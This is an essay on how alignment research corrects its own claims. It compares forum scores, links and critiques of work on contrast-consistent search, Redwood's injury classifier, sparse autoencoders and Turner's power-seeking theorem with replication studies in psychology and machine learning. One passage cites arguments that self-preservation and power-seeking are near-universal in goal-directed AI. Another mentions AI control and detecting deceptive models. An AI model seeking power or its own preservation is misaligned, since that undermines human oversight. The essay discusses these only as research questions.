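In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers whose experiments had been repeated in three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap stayed the same after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of a failed result mentioned the failure. The gap may exist because surprising results attract more citations and are also more likely to be wrong, but that doesn't explain why so few later papers mentioned the failure.

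Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that one project had retested by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5–9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original article also cited the replication. One likely reason is that the project reported all its results together, so someone searching for a particular finding could easily miss its replication.

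*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) looked at four prominent psychology findings that groups of laboratories had retested and strongly contradicted, which made the corrections much harder to miss. Even so, favorable citations of the original studies fell only slightly, and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Some authors cited the replication but still cited the original favorably, and about half of them explicitly defended the original. Defending it is a legitimate response, but many other authors didn't cite the replication at all.

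Citations mostly measure attention from other researchers. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compared the attention that 3,851 retracted papers and similar unretracted papers received on social media, news sites and other online platforms. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, even from news outlets. By the time they were retracted, interest in their findings had already run out, so people were mostly discussing the retraction itself. A late retraction can therefore do little to limit the spread of a false finding.

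On this evidence, alignment researchers have two advantages. They can publish corrections quickly, and they often do so on the same forum as the original claim, where many of the same people will see them.

### Forum scores of claims and corrections

*How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) is a companion forum post to the paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method for finding truth in a model's activations without labels. In it, Burns explained how CCS might help with more capable models. Redwood Research corrected its overly positive account of its injury filter in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Daniel Ziegler posted under the username dmz. The table gives the forum scores of these posts and the reasons two other cases have no comparable scores.

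| Original claim | Score | Correction | Score | Time between | How readers of the original can find the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's post on CCS | 244 | Roger's critique | 164 | 3 months | Automatic link below the post |
| Burns's post on CCS | 244 | Farquhar and colleagues | 149 | 12 months | A reader's review below the post |
| Redwood's first post | 142 | dmz | 143 | 4 months | Notice at the top |
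| Turner's power-seeking post | Same score as the notice | Turner's notice | Same score as the post | Over 3 years | Notice at the top |
| Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* | No voting on the site | Smith and colleagues | No score to compare it with | 17 months | Correction is on a different site |

The two critiques of CCS received 67% and 61% as many points as Burns's post. Redwood's correction received one more point than the original. Critiques and corrections did much better here than studies of other sciences would suggest, though points aren't directly comparable to citations.

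The critiques also scored well compared with ordinary posts on the forum. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists about 50 posts from the four days around Burns's post. Burns's post has the highest score, and either critique's score would have ranked third.

Citation counts would be a poor substitute for these scores. Four of the five corrections exist only as forum posts or notices, which citation databases don't cover reliably, so citations can't be compared consistently across the full set of pairs. The count for CCS would also favor the original, since researchers can easily cite the paper by Burns and colleagues but may not think to cite Roger's forum post.

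The scores are also not strictly comparable, because they come from different dates between May 2024 and August 2026, and scores change over time. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), an essay that links to several of these posts, had 315 points in May 2024, 331 in November 2025 and 337 in August 2026. That is a gain of about 7% in just over two years, which could not explain the gap between Burns's post and its critiques. The two Redwood scores come from the same day, but they differ by one point, which is too little to be meaningful.

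A more serious problem is that votes come from a small, self-selected group of people who vote for different reasons. Some readers of Redwood's correction were rewarding its honesty. In a review on the same page, the LessWrong user habryka praised the team for not always framing its research in a positive light, and was glad that people who overstate something can say "oops", learn and move on. Someone who votes for that reason may never have believed the first post. Another reader thought the correction might be too hard on the project's achievements.

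Corrections can also reach people indirectly. The essay against interpretability research links to Redwood's correction, Burns's post and Roger's critique, and it has a higher score than any of them. Some people probably learned about the problems with CCS from this essay without reading a post about CCS itself.

### Links to CCS and to its first critique

LessWrong lists the posts and comments that link to each post, including some on a related site, the Effective Altruism Forum. These links are the closest thing LessWrong has to citations. Burns's post had 29 by May 2024, and Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* had 14 by August 2026.

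Those totals cover different periods, so it is fairer to compare each post's first 12 months. In that time, Burns's post received 24 links and Roger's received 11. By this measure, the critique got slightly less than half as much attention as the claim.

But Burns's post had a three-month start, and new posts attract the most links. It received 13 in the 88 days before Roger's critique appeared, a rate of about 54 a year. The two can also be compared over the same calendar period, from the day after the critique until the end of April 2024:

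| March 14, 2023 – April 30, 2024 | Links | Links per year |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's post | 15 | 13 |
| Roger's critique | 12 | 11 |

Once both posts were available, people linked to them at nearly the same rate. The drop from 54 to 13 links a year is not evidence that the critique reduced interest in CCS, since most posts get fewer links as they age.

Only two of the 15 posts and comments that linked to Burns's post in this period also linked to Roger's critique. These were the essay against interpretability research and a comment about scheming AI. This 13% share is larger than the 3% von Hippel found in psychology, but the sample is very small. It also counts one article twice because its author posted it on both forums, and it includes lists of popular posts that had no reason to discuss a critique.

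Writers may know about one post and link only to the other. Ten of the 12 posts and comments that linked to Roger's critique didn't link to Burns's post, including the critique by Farquhar and colleagues, who had obviously studied CCS closely. People can also link to the CCS paper instead of Burns's post, or to a different critique instead of Roger's. So the link counts are better evidence that Roger's critique was well known than that particular writers ignored it.

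### Warnings on the original page

A correction on the original page can reach people who would never search for one, but even a prominent warning doesn't always work. In the companion post, Burns listed six things the CCS paper did not show, including that the method could recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that was actively lying. A reader who later reviewed the post for LessWrong especially appreciated this section and found the post much more nuanced than the paper. But three months after Burns's warnings, Roger still thought people had got carried away by the results.

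One person who replied to the review thought that many readers had misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why the method worked, and had expected it to succeed in many cases where it doesn't. Another suggested that the paper was popular for three reasons. It came out soon after an influential report on how to find out what a model knows, when that problem was new and exciting. Interpretability was then perhaps the most popular area of alignment research. And the paper expressed truth as a mathematical condition, an idea that people wanted to work. These are guesses, but they would help explain why a claim can spread faster than the warnings that come with it, since readers were looking for a solution and the list of limitations didn't offer one.

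The review is an unusual kind of correction. The reviewer spent about eight hours on it in January 2024 for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. It summarizes the main results of both critiques, concludes that CCS "does not seem to be a particularly promising technique", and appears directly below Burns's post. The reviewer still rated the post highly for introducing more people to the problem and showing that simple experiments could make progress on it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that readers still believe a post's most exciting claim.

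The paper changed more slowly than the discussion around it. One of the CCS authors had promised Roger that a figure label would be corrected "soon", but the preprint kept the old label until March 2, 2024, nearly a year after Roger's critique. Burns and colleagues posted the preprint's only revision that day.

Turner's warning about his power-seeking work appears at the top of the forum post, but not in the abstract on the NeurIPS website. Many academics will find the paper there or through a list of references.

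The nonprofit LawZero cites the paper in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which appeared in 2025 or later, at least a year and a half after Turner's notice. It lists the theorem among theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". LawZero's claim is about systems that optimize for a goal, so Turner's later doubts about whether training produces such systems don't directly refute it. Still, "near-universal" is stronger than the theorem, which is about what is optimal for most reward functions in certain kinds of environment, and the passage doesn't mention that the theorem's lead author now doubts its relevance.

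Thorstad cites the same paper to argue that such theorems don't establish a serious risk. A database would count his citation and LawZero's the same way, adding one to the paper's total for each. A rising count doesn't show whether people are relying on a claim or arguing against it, so someone would have to read the citations even if the counts were complete.

### Effects on specialists' plans

Scores and links measure attention, but a correction matters more if it changes what people work on. The most direct evidence on this comes from a LessWrong moderator who curated the critique by Farquhar and colleagues, which means the site promoted it to its readers. The moderator wrote that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The moderator also knew of "dozens of people" who had wanted to start working in this direction within the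 last year or two, and considered the critique "quite crucial evidence" about whether they should.

This is one person's impression, and people who want to start a project may not go on to do it. The comment also came too early to show how many people changed their plans. But it does show that the critique appeared while people were still deciding what to work on. In Peng and colleagues' study, interest in the findings had mostly faded by the time a retraction came, whereas in this case a year-old claim was still attracting researchers.

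Farquhar and colleagues, who criticized CCS, had themselves been "pretty excited" about it and had spent a lot of time trying to turn it into a deception detector. By the end, they had largely returned to their earlier view that a full solution to the problem was somewhere between extremely difficult and nearly impossible. They had done their own testing, so they didn't need anyone else's correction, but other groups could avoid repeating the work by reading about it.

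EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, kept working on the problem. Its undated project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes work that builds on CCS. In an account of a successor method, EleutherAI warns that CCS can be "highly variable across different runs, datasets, and models", so a user may need many attempts to get a good probe. The group started from the simpler method based on principal component analysis rather than from the CCS loss. The simpler method had done almost as well as CCS in the original paper.

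Redwood's correction also reached people who make decisions about research. By November 2025, eleven forum posts had linked to it, including a list of technical AI safety directions that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, wanted to support. People advising on what to fund had evidently read the correction, though the link doesn't prove that it affected any grant.

What laboratories did is the best evidence of how much attention the negative results on sparse autoencoders received. Smith and colleagues reduced their own team's work on the method, while Anthropic's researchers were still using it in 2026. The two groups had different uses in mind, so Anthropic's decision to keep using the method doesn't mean that its researchers had missed or ignored the negative results.

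Specialists who read the forums had a good chance of seeing these corrections, and some acted on them. This was true of well-known claims with well-known critics. CCS and Redwood's project attracted attention because people thought they were important, and those who had followed the claims had a reason to read the corrections. A minor claim might never attract a critic, and a correction by an unknown author might get few votes. Specialists who mainly read papers are less likely to see a correction that exists only on a forum.

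### The wider public

People outside the field usually learn about alignment research from the news, where they don't see forum scores or notices added later. METR's finding that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools is a useful test of how much attention corrections get, because it was surprising and easy to quote. News outlets reported it widely in July 2025, and METR published its follow-up in February 2026.

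Nobody seems to have counted how often the press has quoted the 19% since then, so the reach of the follow-up is unknown. A count would have to distinguish accurate uses of the number from outdated ones, since an author who knows about the follow-up could still cite the original result. An article that says "a trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers by 19%" is still accurate, but one from late 2026 that says "AI slows programmers by 19%" presents an old measurement as if it described current tools.

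The follow-up was also harder to report. "AI slows programmers down" fits in a headline and contradicts what most people expect. In the follow-up, developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which made the trial unreliable and probably caused it to underestimate the benefit. That takes several sentences to explain, and there was no trustworthy new percentage to replace the old one. Redwood's correction was much simpler, since the researchers could say that they had sounded too positive.

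News articles can repeat old forecasts. An October 2026 article still led with the date Kokotajlo gave in January, even though he publishes frequent updates and the new figures were easy to find. One article can't show how common this is.

The best evidence about the wider public still comes from other sciences, and it is discouraging. News coverage tends to come when a claim is new, and readers who have moved on have no particular reason to return to it. A forum can put a notice above the original post, but it can't add one to a newspaper article or change what earlier readers remember.

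## Whether informal publishing helps or hinders self-correction

Surveys of scientists in other fields suggest that many doubt something they have published and that few of them say so. Alignment researchers can publish a correction in an afternoon without asking an editor, which removes some of the reasons for silence, but nobody can require them to publish one. The known cases give some evidence that informal publishing helps self-correction and some that it hinders it, but they can't show which effect is larger.

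### Doubts that scientists keep to themselves

The psychologist Dana Carney announced online that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported in an earlier paper. Her statement inspired a project that Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited other psychologists to write about their own published findings if they had lost confidence in the main result because of a mistake they took responsibility for. The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and the team received 13 statements.

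Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine explained that a colleague who wanted to use their public data in a workshop had noticed a problem with their statistical model. They looked into it for a couple of days and agreed. With a better model, the key effect was no longer statistically significant, so they asked the journal to retract their paper.

The team also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% (about 139 people) had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. They had made their doubts public in only 17% of the cases they described, or about 24. Even then, they had mostly used a later paper, a conference talk or social media, where a reader of the original would not see it. The others gave these reasons for staying silent, and could choose several:

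| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough that the finding was wrong | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
| Concern about coauthors' feelings | 33% |
| No appropriate venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

A forum gives researchers a venue for disclosing doubts about their own findings. It also helps with the most common reason for not disclosing them, which is uncertainty, because an author can post a doubt without being sure of it. It doesn't remove the worry about hurting coauthors' feelings. It may also make little difference to findings that attracted no attention, since few people would read the correction.

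Rohrer and colleagues recruited people through social media and mailing lists, including some lists about research methods, and they warn that the sample is not representative. People with doubts about their work may have been more willing to answer. At least 37% of the respondents worked in psychology departments, and about half of those who had lost confidence mainly blamed questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. The 44% and 17% are therefore poor estimates for alignment research. The list of reasons probably applies better, since alignment researchers also have coauthors and reputations.

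### What an admission does to a reputation

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether scientists are right to fear for their reputations. They asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. About half were told the finding was their own, and the rest that it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote on a blog or social media, either admitting to having probably been wrong or insisting that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

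| | Admits error | Doesn't admit error |
|---|---|---|
| How participants would judge someone else | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| How they expected others to judge them | 2.85 | 2.90 |

Participants expected harsher judgment than they said they would give. Admitting the error improved their opinion of another scientist, but they expected it to make almost no difference to other people's opinion of them.

The scenario is close to what happens in alignment research, where people concede points on blogs and forums. But the experiment compares what participants fear with what they say they would do. If they overstated their generosity, the fear could be accurate. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) also points to evidence that such concerns may be well founded, because people think less of a researcher when someone else fails to replicate the researcher's result.

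*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) found that a researcher's response to a failed replication affects their reputation more than the failure itself. The study told 4,786 US adults that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, then asked how various later events would change their opinion of the researcher. The table gives these changes in opinion, measured in standard deviations.

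| What happens next | Rated ability | Rated ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicates the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X fails to replicate it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X fails to replicate it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moves on without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure raised ratings of ability as much as a successful replication by someone else, and raised ratings of ethics more. A smaller group of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, though they were more forgiving of someone who simply moved on. They also thought a scientist with exciting but uncertain results would be more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, so colleagues may respect a self-correction even if it doesn't help the researcher's career.

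Both experiments used imaginary scientists. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied real scientists who had had a paper retracted. They compared the scientists' earlier papers, none of which had been retracted, with papers from the same field and year that had been cited about equally often before the retraction. When the scientists had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year relative to the matched papers, and the loss reached 12.5% after five years. There was no significant loss when the scientists had reported the problem.

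Only 312 of the 1,423 retractions in the database were self-reported. Authors may be more willing to report innocent errors, which readers would forgive anyway, so honesty may not be what protected these authors. These were also formal journal retractions, which alignment researchers hardly ever make. The study is still useful because it found no sign that reporting one's own error damages the reception of one's other work, which is the usual fear.

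### Why informal publishing might help

Rohrer and colleagues note that scientists who try to correct or retract their own journal articles have faced delays and reluctance. They propose, among other remedies, that journals let authors revise published articles and keep the old versions in an archive. arXiv already allows this for preprints. On a forum, an author can put a notice above an old post in minutes, as Turner and Redwood did.

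Forums also give researchers a place to publish results that would make a poor paper. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they did not consider their findings on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a good fit for a paper. If a paper had been the only option, other researchers might have had to infer that the team was losing interest in SAEs from the fact that it had stopped publishing about them.

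Critics can reach authors quickly too. Soon after the preprint on contrast-consistent search (CCS) appeared, a blogger posted *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* on LessWrong. The blogger had emailed Burns to ask whether the method might be finding some strange feature instead of truth. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work "rather than finding some weirder features like this", and the blogger was satisfied. A year after the preprint, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS could instead find whether a review ended in "banana". The exchange was fast and friendly, but the blogger and Burns reached agreement without running the experiment that would have settled the question.

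Redwood went further and gave its critics code, other materials and computing power. They were examining causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing an explanation of how a network performs a task. The method replaces activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, posted in March 2023, showed that wrong explanations can pass. If the replacements raise the network's error by 0.3 on half of the inputs and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the explanation looks perfect. Because the critics had Redwood's code, they didn't have to rebuild the method from a written description, which would have taken time and let Redwood blame any failure on their version.

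Customs also matter where there are no rules. Readers praised Redwood for admitting that it had oversold its injury filter, as the experiments on reputation would predict. Turner modeled his list of mistakes on Scott Alexander's page *Mistakes*, which covers cases where Alexander was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. The page leaves out small slips and failed predictions.

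One entry concerns a bet about whether AI image generators would be able to follow complicated descriptions. Alexander announced after three months that he had won. Edwin Chen then showed the images to many more people, who on average did not think enough of them matched the descriptions, and Alexander retracted the claim. In another entry, Alexander apologizes to a politician for misdescribing his views. A year later, he read the politician's book and added that his original description had been right.

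The page has 57 numbered entries, including 9 from 2021, 10 from 2022 and 5 from 2023. As of November 2025, the newest entry was from December 2023. Alexander may have made no comparable mistakes in nearly two years, or he may have stopped keeping the list. Readers can't tell which, because the list depends entirely on his willingness to maintain it.

### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong's one regular procedure for looking back at old posts is its annual review, which it calls "kind of like our site's peer review process". The site waits at least a year after a post appears before reviewing it, so that excitement has time to fade and flaws have time to emerge. The first review, of posts from 2018, began in November 2019.

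The review of posts from 2024 worked as follows, according to the announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*:

1. Users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
2. For a month, anyone can write reviews, which are comments that assess a post. A post needs at least one review to continue.
3. Users cast final votes, after at least skimming the reviews. The site's moderators use the results to choose the best posts of the year.

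Stronger votes cost disproportionately more. A vote of strength $n$ costs

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

points, so a vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, one of strength 4 costs 10, and one of strength 9 costs 45. Each voter has 500 points, which is enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4. Voters therefore have to decide which posts they care about most.

Most LessWrong posts never get a review. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts that year and nominated 671 of them. Of these, 196, or 4% of all posts, received a review and a positive vote total, and the site chose 50 for display. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, on posts about every subject that LessWrong covers. Of the 5,330 posts from two years earlier, 168 reached the final vote. The organizers of that 2022 edition announced prizes of $50 to $200 for good reviews.

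The LessWrong review is better at identifying good posts than at exposing bad ones. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* asked each participant to write two short reviews explaining how they had got value from the most important posts. One commenter on the 2024 announcement complained that the process "isn't an attempt to falsify" anything, and suggested an "anti-review" of popular posts that turned out to be false or badly confused, while admitting that the social consequences might be worse.

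Another reply suggested comparing the posts that were popular at first with those that did well in the review. This would find posts that people no longer value, but those posts weren't necessarily wrong. A post about a new model, for example, could be accurate but out of date.

The rules also discourage criticism. If a post has no reviews, a critical review moves it into the final vote, where it might win a place among the year's best. A critic who wants to keep the post out does better to say nothing, or to wait until someone else has praised it. A commenter proposed marking some reviews as critical and not counting them when deciding whether a post reaches the final vote.

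Critics get some visibility if the post wins, because the site features winning posts together with critical reviews that have at least 10 points. One leading candidate was a post about AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. People skimming the list of winners see John Wentworth's objection to it.

The review can therefore reduce confidence in a claim without lowering the post's ranking, as it did with CCS. Someone who sees only the ranking would miss the reviewer's verdict on the method.

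### Why informal publishing might hinder correction

Authors can correct an informal post within minutes, but nothing requires them to do so. After publishing his essay on reward, Turner took nearly ten months to add a warning to his power-seeking post. No editor or publisher was responsible for that delay. A journal might not have been faster, but a reader who noticed the conflict between the essay and the post could have complained to the journal's editors.

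Informal corrections have no standard form. Databases can mark a journal article as retracted, and Lu and colleagues could study 1,423 retractions because the notices were indexed. A similar study of alignment research would require reading thousands of posts to find sentences such as "I no longer stand by this", and it would still miss silent edits.

The field is small, so critics often work with the people they criticize. Roger, who wrote the first detailed critique of CCS, later co-wrote a successor to it with Burns. Redwood supplied computing power to people looking for faults in its technique. These relationships made the criticism better informed, but they could also discourage it, because a researcher may hesitate to embarrass a friend, a mentor or a likely future employer. In the survey by Rohrer and colleagues, a third of the scientists who had stayed silent were worried about their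 coauthors' feelings. In a small field, researchers could have the same worry about many other people.

Researchers also have financial reasons to stay quiet about disappointing results. Nonprofits depend on donors, who may prefer to fund a success. Companies publish research about their own products on their own websites, and can decline to publish a result that would embarrass them. Redwood and MIRI both announced disappointing results despite depending on donors, so these pressures don't always prevent disclosure. But withheld results are the least likely to become known, so the public announcements aren't enough to judge how strong the pressures are.

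Projects that end without a publication are even harder to find. A team that drops a method after three months has no published claim to correct. Writing a forum post would take a few days at most, but the team could spend those days on a new project. This may partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found so few negative results on SAEs before their own.

### Refutations in peer-reviewed machine learning

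Some of these problems would remain if alignment researchers published only through peer review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences have no good way to correct what they publish. The conferences generally lack editors who could remove a flawed paper after acceptance or attach a correction to it. Authors rarely withdraw accepted papers, even when they acknowledge mistakes. ICLR, a major conference, allows public comments on submissions, but few people see them.

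One of their examples comes from research on training language models with human feedback. In a method called best-of-$n$, a model writes $n$ answers and a scoring system picks the best one. Researchers want to know how far this moves the answers from what the model would normally write, and they measure the change with a quantity called KL divergence. A 2020 OpenAI paper treated it as equal to

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

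which is about 0.64 when $n$ is 4. But suppose that a model always writes the same answer. Picking the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true value is 0. Later researchers showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. By then others had used it to study what happens when developers optimize a model too hard against an imperfect scoring system. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had gone back to check whether those results changed.

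In another example, a paper on a method called Doc2Vec had almost 14,000 citations, although its second author had said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites. In a third example, a researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because its authors had tuned the competing method badly. The researcher explained this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because they had concluded that the field wouldn't value one.

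Schaeffer and colleagues also dislike the informal alternative, which they call "digital frontier justice". No independent expert checks a critique on social media, the critic's number of followers may matter more than the evidence, and people who don't use the site don't see the argument. Peer review gives a flawed paper authority, so the researchers who wrote it can dismiss an informal critic and wait until people lose interest.

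This imbalance is smaller in alignment research when the claim and the critique are both forum posts. It existed for CCS, because Burns and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR in 2023 and Roger's critique was a forum post. One of the paper's authors still conceded most of Roger's points, although no rule required a reply.

### The proposed conference track

Schaeffer and colleagues want the large conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Referees would judge whether a critique was rigorous, addressed a central part of the original paper, was constructive, and changed what the field believed about influential work. The original authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own work.

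The proposers chose the name because many misleading papers are reproducible. For example, several research groups predicted that AI models would quickly deteriorate if developers trained them on text from earlier models. In their experiments, they trained each new model only on the previous one's output. Other researchers found little or no deterioration when they kept the original human data in the mixture, which is closer to what developers would do. Rerunning the first experiments would have confirmed their results without revealing that the setup was unrealistic.

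One objection is that good critiques already get published. A 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award. The proposers answer that such papers are harder to get past referees, who may not care about the work being criticized or may have helped write it. They add that NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks for similar reasons. NeurIPS now accepts papers under the heading "Negative Results", but the proposal would also involve the original authors and permanently link the critique to the original paper.

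The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposers rely on referees to reject these, but they also complain that conferences have too few qualified ones. A refutation can be wrong too. One team reported that a defense against manipulated images was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. The proposers suggest inviting the original authors into the review to catch such errors, but this would give people with a stake in the result some influence over it.

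Their evidence also has limits. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because little peer-reviewed research exists on what happens to critiques after publication. Several of their examples come from disputes they took part in.

The proposers want to build on related efforts. ICLR's 2018 Reproducibility Challenge grew into a separate conference. The ML Retrospectives workshops, held at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, invited authors to discuss and correct their own earlier papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies and gives them a certification, though one researcher had to argue hard with indifferent referees to get a critique accepted there.

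The proposed track would cover only part of alignment research, because it would deal with papers from machine-learning conferences. Critiques of CCS or Turner's power-seeking theorem would qualify, but apparently not critiques of Anthropic's web articles, Redwood's announcement or the *AI 2027* forecast, however influential the original.

### The known cases compared

The table applies both arguments to the main corrections in alignment research.

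| Claim | Who corrected it | Where the correction first appeared | Time after the claim | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS finds truth | Roger, an outsider | Forum | 3 months | None known |
| SAE probes compete with ordinary ones | The original authors | Preprint | A few months | Yes (ICML) |
| SAEs leave mainly engineering problems | Smith and colleagues, at another company | Forum | 17 months | None known |
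| "Dog neurons" store a car | Cammarata, one of the authors | Online essay | Over 6 years | None known |
| Redwood's filter was a clear advance | The original authors | Forum | 4 months | Yes (NeurIPS) |
| The power-seeking theorem matters for alignment | Turner, its lead author | Notice on a forum post | Over 3 years | None known |
| *AI 2027*'s model supports its early dates | titotal, an outsider | Blog and forum | 11 weeks | None known |

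All seven corrections first appeared outside peer review, and only two have a known peer-reviewed version. Without preprints and forums, some of them would never have been published, and the rest would have appeared later. Smith and colleagues had decided against writing a paper, and nobody would publish a paper just to say that a project's announcement had been too optimistic.

The quickest outside critiques also depended on the original authors releasing their code, which let the critics run it. LessWrong dates titotal's post to June 19, 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* appeared, and Roger's critique of CCS came about as quickly. An informal post without code or data can be as hard to check as a journal article without them.

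The slowest corrections came from authors who had to change their minds first. Cammarata needed better tools, and Turner needed to rethink what reward does. Publishing on a forum can shorten the time between deciding that a claim is wrong and saying so, but that is often a small part of the time a correction takes.

Peer review would not necessarily have prevented the errors, since CCS and Turner's theorem both passed it. But the table can't show that informal publishing is better than peer review at self-correction, because it contains only informal corrections. The table also leaves out any correction that a coauthor, employer or funder discouraged.

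### Why seven corrections don't give a rate

A reader might want to divide the number of corrections by the number of claims and compare the result with psychology. Even if someone counted all the claims, the result would be hard to interpret. The share of claims that their authors publicly correct is

$$e \times d \times s$$

where $e$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $d$ is the chance that the authors of a wrong claim find out, and $s$ is the chance that they then say so. The table compares two imaginary fields:

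| | Wrong claims ($e$) | Authors find out ($d$) | They say so ($s$) | Publicly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Field B | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

A high rate of public correction could mean that researchers are honest, that they make many mistakes, or that they have many good critics. For example, authors in two fields could correct the same 5% of claims even if most of those who discover an error in one field hide it and everyone in the other admits it.

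In the psychologists' project, about 12% of the people in the anonymous survey (38 people) had lost confidence in a finding for reasons that met the project's strict conditions for a public statement. The open call for such statements was available to thousands of researchers and produced 13. Counting only the statements would have made these doubts seem much rarer than they were.

Rohrer and colleagues have published their survey, so alignment researchers could estimate $s$ by answering the same questions anonymously. Estimating $e$ and $d$ would also require retesting a random sample of claims.
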